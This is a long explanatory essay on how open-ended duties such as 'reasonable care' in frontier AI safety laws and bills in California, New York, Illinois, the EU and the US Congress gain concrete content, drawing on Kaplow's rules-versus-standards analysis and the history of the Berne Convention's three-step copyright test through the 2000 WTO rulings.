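# How reasonableness standards in AI safety law acquire concrete meaning

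## Rules, standards and how a vague duty gains content

Laws and bills on the safety of advanced AI often state their central duties in open terms. A company must take "reasonable care", have "appropriate safeguards", or keep a risk at an "acceptable" level, and legislators leave others to work out later what those words require. Judges in accident cases have relied on the word "reasonable" for generations, and similar phrases appear in data security and copyright law. But engineers at an AI company need to know which tests to run on a new model, for how long, and what result should stop the release. They cannot get those answers from the word "reasonable", and the other possible sources differ considerably in speed, authority and quality.

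Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Courts need a definition that is easier to check, so legislators tend to use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A duty of care is a much older idea that isn't specific to AI. It is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other people in foreseeable ways. Drivers owe it to other road users and surgeons owe it to patients, and someone who causes injury by breaching it may have to pay compensation. A company could breach its duty of care while following its own safety framework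 to the letter, if the framework was poor, and it could also depart from the framework on some point and still have taken reasonable care.

### Content before the conduct, or after it

Lawyers use the words "rule" and "standard" loosely. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, distinguishes them by when they get their content. A rule's content is set before people act, while a legal standard gets most of its content afterwards, when a court or other adjudicator applies it to what somebody did. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a legal standard. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses pollution as an example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide, after a spill, whether the substance was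 hazardous. A technical standard, by contrast, is a published specification or method that a standards body or industry group has agreed on.

Rules and standards are the ends of a scale, and most law sits between them. A ban on hazardous releases moves toward the rule end if legislators add a partial list of substances or some criteria for deciding what is hazardous. It can also move that way without a list, if everyone knows that the courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. Kaplow treats that situation as essentially a rule, because the classification depends on how much of the law's content people know in advance, whatever the wording. This is probably Kaplow's most useful idea for explaining how vague duties gain content, because it means a law can move a long way along the scale over decades while its text stays the same.

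Rules can distinguish between cases more finely than standards do. Tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax or what precautions seemed appropriate. Kaplow rejects the argument that standards must be subtler because courts can look at everything while rulemakers have to generalize. That argument assumes that courts will spend almost unlimited effort on each case, but nobody commissions extensive expert studies for a negligence claim over a modest sum. How finely the law distinguishes between cases is therefore a separate matter from when it does so.

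Schuett and colleagues also describe a spectrum, from principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to rules that prescribe a particular test protocol. Their spectrum measures how specific a requirement is, while Kaplow's measures how early it gets its content. The two usually go together, but a flat ban on releasing any model above a certain size would be a pure rule in Kaplow's sense despite being very blunt.

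### What each costs

Kaplow's argument is about who pays to work out what conduct the law should demand, and how often. Under a rule, the legislature or an agency does this work once, at the start, at some expense. A standard is cheap to draft, but every company has to study the matter itself and guess what a court will think, and if a dispute follows, the court has to repeat the work.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per case. A case is any occasion on which someone must apply the law, such as when a company plans a release or a court judges one. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 5*n*. At 22 cases the standard is still cheaper, at 120 against 122. At 23 the rule becomes cheaper, at 123 against 125, and the gap widens by 4 with every further case.

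If the rule goes out of date after every ten cases and has to be rewritten for another 100, each batch of ten cases costs 110 under the rule. Each batch costs 50 under the standard, plus a one-time 10 for drafting. The standard is therefore cheaper however many cases there are.

| Cases so far | Rule that lasts | Rule rewritten every 10 cases | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 60 |
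| 22 | 122 | 322 | 120 |
| 23 | 123 | 323 | 125 |
| 50 | 150 | 550 | 260 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,100 | 510 |

*Total cost in illustrative units.*

The second result depends on two assumptions that favour the standard. The first is that each rewrite costs as much as the original rule. If a revision costs only 30, later batches of ten cost 40 under the rule against 50 under the standard, and the rule is cheaper overall by the end of the seventh batch. The second is that applying the standard still costs 5 as the technology changes. Kaplow points out that the prospect of change makes a standard harder to predict too. If applying it costs 12, the rule is cheaper even with a full rewrite every ten cases. Tax legislators and regulatory agencies write detailed rules and revise them all the time, so fast change does not by itself justify vague drafting.

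Rules also have an advantage in their effect on behaviour, because people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to do it. Uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. Because negligence is all or nothing, slightly more care can free a company from a very large liability, so a company that cannot tell how much care is required has reason to take more than it needs to. Kaplow mentions the suggestion that doctors practise overly defensive medicine for this reason. But severe uncertainty can also produce too little care, presumably because an extra precaution then barely changes the odds of losing in court.

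Whether rules or standards suit frontier AI better depends on the number of cases and on how long a rule would last. The number of cases is hard to judge. There are few frontier developers and few lawsuits, which would seem to favour standards, but Kaplow warns that an activity can be frequent even where reported court decisions are rare, and each developer makes a long series of decisions about training, testing and release. Schuett and colleagues expect specific rules to become outdated quickly and to encourage box-ticking, which is part of their case for starting with principles and moving toward rules later. The table fits that view, but only because it assumes a rule would be short-lived.

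### Four things that "concrete" can mean

Concretization is the process by which an open-ended legal phrase comes to require identifiable conduct. The textbook example is precedent, which Kaplow describes as converting a standard, perhaps only partially, into a rule. Kaplow is not much impressed by this method, because whoever sets the precedent must eventually formulate a rule anyway, and until then everyone goes without the guidance. Suppose, in the illustrative figures, that a court spends 90 in the 20th case to settle the meaning for good. The total by then is 200, compared with 120 for a rule written at the start, so waiting adds 80. Waiting can be worthwhile if people learn something in the meantime, but Kaplow thinks courts often announce precedents knowing little more than anyone knew at the beginning.

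Calling a phrase "more concrete" can mean that it is more specific, more predictable, more binding or more correct, and people who discuss vague laws often fail to distinguish these meanings. Suppose a statute requires "reasonable testing" before a company releases a model, and a trial judge decides that one company should have given outside testers at least two weeks. The phrase is now more specific, but it may be no more predictable, because another judge could well decide on a month. If trial rulings do not bind other courts, it is no more binding either.

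Outcomes can also become predictable while the duty stays vague. If companies nearly always win these cases, their lawyers can forecast the outcome with some confidence and still have no idea what testing the statute requires. A supreme court could also hold that "reasonable testing" means the testing a prudent developer would carry out. Every lower court would then have to use that formula, even though it adds almost nothing to the statute's wording.

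Correctness is the hardest of the four to observe because it depends on whether the conduct the law ends up requiring serves the law's purpose, and people may disagree about that purpose. Suppose the legislature writes two weeks of testing into the statute, which makes the duty specific, predictable and binding. If dangerous behaviour in a model typically takes a month of testing to find, the requirement is wrong, and companies will still comply with it. The reverse also happens when a researcher works out and publishes exactly which test is needed, but the law doesn't change.

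### Three channels

A vague phrase can gain content through court decisions, through official guidance and delegated rules, or through industry practice.

Judges give a vague phrase meaning one dispute at a time. They can answer only the question the parties bring, after the conduct has taken place, and if the parties settle, there is no judgment for others to read. A judgment carries authority, at least in systems where lower courts must follow precedent, but it rests on limited information. The court learns from the case in front of it, or from a handful of similar ones, whereas a commissioned study might have covered the whole field.

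Regulators and other public bodies can act before any harm occurs. An agency can make delegated rules under a power given to it by the legislature, and these bind companies much as a statute does. Guidance, in which an agency explains how it interprets the law or plans to enforce it, is weaker because courts are usually free to disagree. Kaplow observes, however, that even the public statements of enforcement agencies guide later conduct and rulings to some degree. The quality of these rules and guidance depends on what the agency knows. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators of frontier AI have limited expertise and access to information, and that they are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

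Industry practice consists of what companies do and the technical standards and codes they agree on. It is not law, but it gains legal weight when a court accepts common practice as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, or when legislators or regulators refer to a technical standard by name. Practice can form quickly, and the people who shape it know the technology, but they are also the people the duty is supposed to restrain. Schuett and colleagues assume both that frontier developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that their incentives do not match the public interest. If every company tests for two weeks because release schedules allow only that, two weeks may become the standard of care even if nobody has asked whether it is enough.

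The channels influence one another. An agency may copy a technical standard into its guidance, and a court may then rely on that guidance. AI law has no phrase old enough to show how the channels work over a long period.

Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets countries permit copying without the author's consent under three conditions, which lawyers call the three-step test. In the English text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, countries may permit copying only "in certain special cases", and the copying must not "conflict with a normal exploitation of the work" or "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author". TRIPS, the 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property, extends the test to other exclusive rights and protects the "right holder" instead of the author. KEI, in *More on the 3-step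 test in global copyright negotiations*, sees a more corporate focus in the change from author to "right holder". Some of the test's vagueness is typical of treaties, which usually contain more general and open-ended language than national statutes, as Ricketson (2003) notes in *WIPO Study on Limitations and Exceptions of Copyright and Related Rights*.

A copyright test is useful evidence about AI duties because its key words, such as "normal", "unreasonably" and "legitimate", are about as open as "reasonable care", and people have been interpreting them since 1967. Negotiators carried the test's three conditions into three later treaties, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute panel worked through them phrase by phrase in a published report. This detailed record helps show how courts, officials and industries treat such words over decades.

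## Open-ended duties in frontier AI laws and bills

Unlike the copyright test, many of the open-ended phrases in frontier AI law exist only in bills or drafts, and American legislators have gone back and forth on whether to use them. The first state bills would have required developers to keep the risk from their models reasonable, which is a substantive duty because it concerns the precautions themselves. The laws that states have since adopted require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This is mostly a disclosure duty, which a company violates by hiding something or departing from its own framework, so a company with weak precautions can still comply. Some federal proposals from 2026 would again make compliance depend on whether the precautions are adequate.

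### Reasonable care in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, came closest to ordinary negligence law. It would have covered developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. They would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model while such a risk remained. Legislators changed the original wording, "reasonable assurance", to "reasonable care" in August 2024.

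Each developer would have written its own safety protocol, taking account of industry best practices and official guidance. The state attorney general would have enforced the duty in court, and the bill listed factors for judges to consider when deciding whether a developer's care was reasonable. The protocols, enforcement and listed factors would all have helped define reasonable care, but courts would have made the final decision.

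Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly for reasons other than the vagueness of "reasonable care". In his veto message, he criticised the bill for covering models based on their cost and computing power, since smaller models might be just as dangerous, and for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

New York's legislature passed a similar duty in June 2025. The first version of the RAISE Act required developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their frontier models to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could sue, so the meaning of "appropriate" would have come mainly from those lawsuits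 and from what developers did in anticipation of them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after she and the legislature agreed to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the duty with requirements modelled on a newer California law, rather than specifying which safeguards were appropriate.

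The amended act is more specific than the original, but most of the new detail concerns reporting. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and every three months the largest ones must summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The amended act gives engineers no more guidance than the original on which safeguards are good enough.

### Publish a framework and follow it

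SB 53 is the California law that New York copied. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models above the same computing threshold, and its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk.

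The statute requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards. This is somewhat weaker than Brookings's description, which says the frameworks must show alignment with those standards. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

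The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same definitions and the same framework duty as California's law. The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services, which enforces the act, can make rules to implement it "as needed", whereas California's overseeing agency has no such broad power, as DWT points out. Penalties in New York start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations.

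Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The legislature had passed it by June, when the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed it as an enacted law based, like the other two, on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Framework laws turn a company's own promises into legal obligations. The company decides what "adequate" testing means, and the state holds it to that decision. This makes the duty quite predictable for the company but rewards vague promises. Suppose Company A's framework commits it to 200 hours of outside testing for biological weapons risks, while Company B's commits it to whatever testing it judges sufficient. If A does 150 hours and B does 20, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't.

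Some provisions, however, discourage vague or easily abandoned commitments. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a promise. Outsiders can also compare frameworks and embarrass the company whose framework is vaguest. New York's regulator might use its rulemaking power to demand more detail, but it is less clear whether that power extends to the quality of the safeguards.

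These statutes still contain open-ended terms. A framework must address "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and someone must decide which risks are foreseeable. New York's 72-hour reporting period can start once a developer has facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. In these provisions, reasonableness mostly governs what companies say and report.

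### Two sets of phrases in the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted substantive duties in 2024 and has kept them. The EU AI Act uses one set of open-ended phrases for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models, partly for historical reasons. The Act began as a product-safety law for particular uses of AI, and in 2023 the EU "scrambled" to modify it for generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

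High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Their providers must identify known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against them, taking account of the generally acknowledged "state of the art". They must keep reducing the risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". That provision does not specify who makes the judgment, but it will often be the provider, because providers carry out the required assessment of many high-risk systems themselves.

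The Act's definitions give limited help. For example, the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". The drafters expected European standards bodies to supply most of the detail through technical standards. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, regulators presume that it complies with the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028.

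The duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" affect frontier developers more directly. The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and have an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

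The EU AI Act's requirement that remaining risk be "acceptable" applies to high-risk systems and is not among the duties for general-purpose models. Read literally, the duty to mitigate risks from general-purpose models has no limit, because the Act sets no standard for how much mitigation is enough. Its drafters left that mainly to a code of practice. The Commission enforces these duties itself, and its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties started to apply.

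### The federal proposals of 2026

For some time, the US government mainly opposed state laws. President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge those that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The policy debate shifted after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, attributes the shift to the model's unprecedented ability in cyber operations. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that published a blueprint for federal law (ARI, 2026), described the administration as regularly preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria".

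The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the bill tracker PolicyRisk lists as H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that they drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That June draft already defined "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

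In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the phrase means mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whoever applies it has to consider the probability and size of both. This is a rather different test from "reasonable care", though it seems more precise because it is worded like a calculation.

Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $40 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk. Now suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe, avoiding $10 billion in expected losses. A negligence court would probably find it unreasonable to omit the safeguard. Yet the model meets the bill's definition without it, because the definition compares total benefits with total risk and doesn't require further precautions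 that are worth their cost.

The bill's test can also be stricter than negligence. A model with $5 billion in benefits and a $6 billion expected loss fails it, even if the developer has taken every feasible precaution. The definition doesn't specify whose benefits count, over what period, or how to weigh deaths against economic gains. The result may depend almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, which nobody can reliably estimate.

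The definition would matter most for the largest companies. Any frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of its compliance. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed private body, to judge whether their risk mitigation is adequate. FAI likewise distinguishes checking large developers against a framework they have chosen from vetting whether very large developers' practices are adequate.

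IVOs would propose methods for measuring acceptable mitigation. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would approve those methods when granting licences and would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the phrase a benchmark for IVO assessments, and mentions no separate ban on releasing a model that falls short of it. The phrase's effect would therefore depend largely on what happens after a bad assessment, including what corrective action the developer has to take.

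The commerce secretary's power to stop a model depends on another phrase, "imminent catastrophic risk". An initial emergency order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer challenged the order, the secretary would have to justify it. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

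Senate negotiators used the older language of negligence. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not immediately determine what would qualify as "reasonable".

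Those two descriptions could lead to quite different laws. A company can sincerely design a product with the goal of preventing catastrophe and still do too little. A duty to prove that precautions are reasonable would be more demanding, and it would depart from ordinary negligence, where an injured person usually has to prove that the defendant was careless. The company would have to prove its precautions reasonable to an official before anyone was hurt. That could give the phrase a concrete meaning much earlier than litigation would, provided the secretary explained what counted as sufficient proof.

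Negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Trump suggested that existing powers were enough. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz said a committee vote could happen only in the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On 16 October, Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide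 "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

Courts would therefore be almost the only official source of meaning, and they would hear only cases the Commerce Department chose to bring. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

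Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other objections. Neither response definitely resolves the evaluators' lack of standards, which is arguably the larger problem for anyone trying to find out what the duty requires.

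Other members of Congress want to leave more room for the states. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks and emergency powers, with federal law as a minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's wording, so there is no settled phrase to interpret yet.

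In October a House Democrat proposed draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. More lawsuits would give courts more chances to decide what careful development involves. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

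| Measure | Central duty | Who must comply | Who mainly supplies the meaning | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | "Reasonable care" | Developers above compute and cost thresholds | Courts | Vetoed 2024 |
| RAISE, first version (New York) | "Appropriate safeguards" | Large developers | Courts | Replaced March 2026 |
| RAISE, amended | Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | Developers, state regulator | Takes effect January 2027 |
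| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | Developers | In force |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Safety framework and reporting | Frontier developers | Developers | Enacted 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Acceptable" remaining risk | Providers | Standards bodies | Adopted; delay proposed 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Assess and mitigate" systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Code of practice | In force |
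| FRONTIER Act | "Acceptable levels" of mitigation | Very large developers | IVOs, Commerce Department | Introduced; update announced |
| Senate proposal | "Duty of care" | Developers of the most advanced models | Undecided | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation | Frontier developers | Evaluators, courts | Leaked; revision promised |
| SAFE AI Act | Framework and outside checks | Frontier developers | Undecided | Outline only |

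### How well the pattern holds

New York best supports the view that lawmakers retreated from substantive duties, because its legislature passed a reasonableness duty and then removed it from the same act. California is a weaker example because Governor Newsom vetoed one bill and signed a different one, and his veto message was mostly about which models the law should cover. Illinois enacted a framework law after California had shown that one could pass, so its law is little evidence that anyone there had considered "reasonable care" and rejected it.

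SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE both already required a written safety protocol. Later legislators kept that document and added reporting duties, but stopped requiring that the precautions in it be good enough. They left ordinary negligence law in place, so a developer that injures people may still have to show a court that it was careful. The FRONTIER Act would also preserve "generally applicable laws", which presumably include negligence, although it would block new state duties aimed specifically at catastrophic AI risk.

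Among the federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act most clearly brings back a substantive requirement, but its test of adequacy applies only to the top tier. The Senate's "duty of care" sounds broader, but its wording is not public. Anthropic's draft would require outside assessment and would deny any agency the power to define a good result. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, so for now the American laws that deal specifically with catastrophic risk from frontier models are the states' framework laws.

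### The case for each approach

Supporters of disclosure can point out that legislators do not yet know which precautions work. A framework law lets companies try different methods and gives the state a record of the results that it can use to write better rules later. Schuett and colleagues similarly argue for starting with principles while regulators learn, but they want regulators to closely supervise how companies apply them. Framework laws have also attracted enough support to pass in three large states.

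Disclosure also limits officials' discretion. If a law says only that models must be acceptably safe, an administration can be strict with a company it dislikes and lenient with its friends, and neither company can easily prove that it met the standard. ARI has already complained about releases stopped on "unspecified criteria". Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch that had already targeted it. A requirement to follow a published document gives officials less room for such treatment, because anyone can compare the document with what the company did.

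Critics answer that a company can comply with its own framework and still be dangerous. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Their argument is strongest where an extra precaution would cost a company a great deal and mostly benefit other people, because the company's own framework is then likely to require too little.

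A substantive duty would bind a company even if its own framework is weak, including in situations the company never imagined when writing it. But courts define a bare duty of "reasonable care" only when someone sues, and in this field the case that settles the meaning might follow a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would address that delay by having IVOs continually assess the largest developers. If the IVOs are competent and independent, a substantive duty seems clearly better than a company's promise to follow its own framework. If they are neither, the government will have certified weak precautions as acceptable, and a company later sued for negligence will be able to show the court the certificate.

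## The three-step test from 1967 to the WTO rulings of 2000

The three-step test dates from 1967, when governments met in Stockholm to revise the Berne Convention. They wanted to add a general right of reproduction, the author's exclusive right to authorise copying. National copyright laws already treated this right as fundamental, but the treaty did not expressly guarantee it. Senftleben explains in *Copyright, Limitations and the Three-Step Test* (2004) that adding it depended on finding wording for exceptions that governments could accept.

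### Why the conference chose open wording

Before the conference, a study group from the Swedish government and BIRPI, WIPO's predecessor, surveyed national laws. It found 14 common kinds of exception, including quotation, school books, news reporting, private use, library photocopying and copies for blind readers. The group thought it "vain to suppose" that countries would give up many of these.

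Governments had dealt with a similar problem in Brussels in 1948, when they added a right of public performance. Many countries let people perform works without permission at religious services, charity events or military band concerts. Delegates left those exceptions out of the treaty text and noted in the conference report that countries could make "minor reservations". This worked for small exceptions, but the exceptions to copying were much more varied, and some were large.

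The study group also considered listing every permitted exception, but rejected the idea because it feared that legislators would copy the whole list into national law and abolish payments that some countries guaranteed to authors. Its 1964 draft allowed exceptions only for "specified purposes" that did not compete economically with the work.

A committee of government experts proposed a compromise in 1965. Its draft named two permitted purposes, private use and judicial or administrative use, and added a general clause for other "particular cases". Countries could not agree on even this short list in Stockholm. France wanted to replace "private use" with "individual or family use", so that companies could not claim that their own copying was private. The Netherlands wanted to limit the second purpose to "strictly" judicial or administrative purposes. The United Kingdom thought that naming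 either purpose could harm authors and publishers, and proposed keeping only the general clause. India wanted to add compulsory licences, which let people use a work without the author's consent if they pay.

The British proposal won with slight changes. India thought the result too narrow, and other countries thought it too generous. Israel had already complained that the general clause was uncertain. According to Senftleben, the proposal succeeded because it was open enough that countries with opposing views could all expect their own exceptions to fit.

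The word "unreasonably" also came from the British proposal. The 1965 draft would have ruled out any copying "contrary to the legitimate interests of the author", but the new text ruled out only copying that unreasonably prejudiced those interests. Britain wanted to protect publishers, but its proposal softened one of the conditions as well as deleting the list.

Kaplow's comparison of the costs of rules and standards doesn't quite fit these events. The delegates chose a standard because they could not agree on a rule, not because they expected later interpreters to know more. Without some clause on exceptions, the treaty might have included no general right of reproduction.

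### The photocopying illustration

The committee that settled the wording gave one example of how to apply it. Its chairman, the German copyright scholar Eugen Ulmer, also had the delegates put "normal exploitation" before "legitimate interests" in the text. The committee's report explains that copying is not allowed at all if it conflicts with normal exploitation. If it does not, the next question is whether it unreasonably prejudices the author's legitimate interests.

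The report then applies this to photocopying. Making a "very large number" of copies may be forbidden because it conflicts with normal exploitation. A "rather large number" for use in industry may be acceptable if national law requires the companies to pay fairly. A small number may be made without payment, particularly for individual or scientific use.

This was the first attempt to give the phrases content. It established that payment can make a prejudice reasonable but cannot make copying permissible if it conflicts with normal exploitation, a point the treaty text leaves open. The illustration is much less helpful about quantities. A chemical company that copies 300 journal articles a month could infer that it should probably pay, but it could not tell whether 3,000 would be too many even with payment.

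Senftleben traces the industrial example to German law. In 1955 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a company's photocopying of journal articles for internal use did not count as personal use. Industry and the book trade responded in 1958 with an agreement under which companies paid a lump sum. The German legislature then included a right to payment in its 1965 copyright act, which Ulmer's work had strongly influenced, and two years later Ulmer explained the treaty test in the same terms. A court, an industry agreement and a statute had therefore all contributed to the example before it reached the treaty.

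Its legal weight is less certain than its origin. Ricketson suggests that when a committee chairman explains a provision at a diplomatic conference and nobody objects, the explanation may count as an agreement between the parties, which would help establish the treaty's ordinary meaning. Otherwise it is only preparatory work, which interpreters may use to confirm a meaning they have already reached or to resolve an obscure or absurd one. Ricketson notes that at least one leading commentator finds it debatable whether such an explanation counts as an agreement.

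### How the wording spread

Negotiators reused the test in three later copyright instruments and adapted it for patents. They changed what it covered and whom it protected but did not define its main phrases.

| Provision | Rights covered | Whose interests count | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berne Convention, Article 9(2), 1967 | Reproduction | Author | Original test |
| TRIPS, Article 13, 1994 | Exclusive rights in copyright generally | Right holder | Countries must "confine" exceptions to the test |
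| TRIPS, Article 30, 1994 | Patent rights | Patent owner, taking account of third parties | "Limited exceptions" replaces "certain special cases" |
| WIPO Copyright Treaty, Article 10, 1996 | Rights in that treaty and in Berne | Author | Agreed statement on digital exceptions |
| EU Directive 2001/29, Article 5(5), 2001 | Rights covered by the directive's exceptions | Right holder | Further check on a fixed list of exceptions |

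TRIPS extended the test to performing and broadcasting and let one government challenge another's exceptions before a WTO panel. TRIPS also added third parties' interests to the patent version of the test but, as KEI points out, not to the copyright version.

The WIPO Copyright Treaty went back to protecting "the author". Its negotiators added an agreed statement that countries could extend existing exceptions "into the digital environment" and devise new ones suited to it. They made clear that the test was not meant to freeze the exceptions of 1967, but did not explain in the statement which new ones would be "appropriate".

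The EU directive uses the test differently from Berne. It contains a closed list of exceptions that member states may adopt, and Article 5(5) adds that these "shall only be applied" in cases that satisfy the three conditions. The list therefore helps determine which exceptions are allowed, which Berne left to the test's open wording, but a listed exception can still fail the test.

American negotiators also put the wording into trade agreements. KEI traces it through ten of them, from NAFTA in 1994 to the agreement with South Korea that took effect in 2012. Senftleben notes that the test had attracted little academic attention before 2000, and asks whether it was only a "fig leaf for the helplessness of international policy makers". In 2000, two WTO panels had to decide what it meant.

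### The patent ruling: Canada and generic medicines

In the first case, the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, challenged two exceptions in Canada's patent law that helped makers of generic medicines compete soon after a patent expired. The regulatory review exception let them make and use a patented drug during the patent term to obtain the safety regulator's approval. The stockpiling exception let them manufacture the drug during the last six months of the term and store it for sale afterwards.

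Article 30 of TRIPS allows only "limited exceptions" to patent rights, and the WTO panel read this to mean a small reduction in the owner's legal rights. Canada argued that an exception was limited as long as the owner kept the exclusive right to sell to consumers during the patent term. The panel disagreed, because patents also give owners separate rights to stop others from making and using the product. Canada's law did not cap how much competitors could stockpile, so it removed those two rights completely for six months. The panel therefore found that the stockpiling exception was not "limited" and did not consider the other conditions. It also declined to specify how large a reduction would be too large.

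The panel found that the regulatory review exception was limited because it let competitors do only what the approval process required. They might have to produce substantial test batches, but they could not sell them. The panel accepted that the exception could cost patent owners a lot of money. Generic companies needed about three to six and a half years to develop a product and get it approved, and without the exception, the owner might have kept the market to itself for part of that time after the patent expired.

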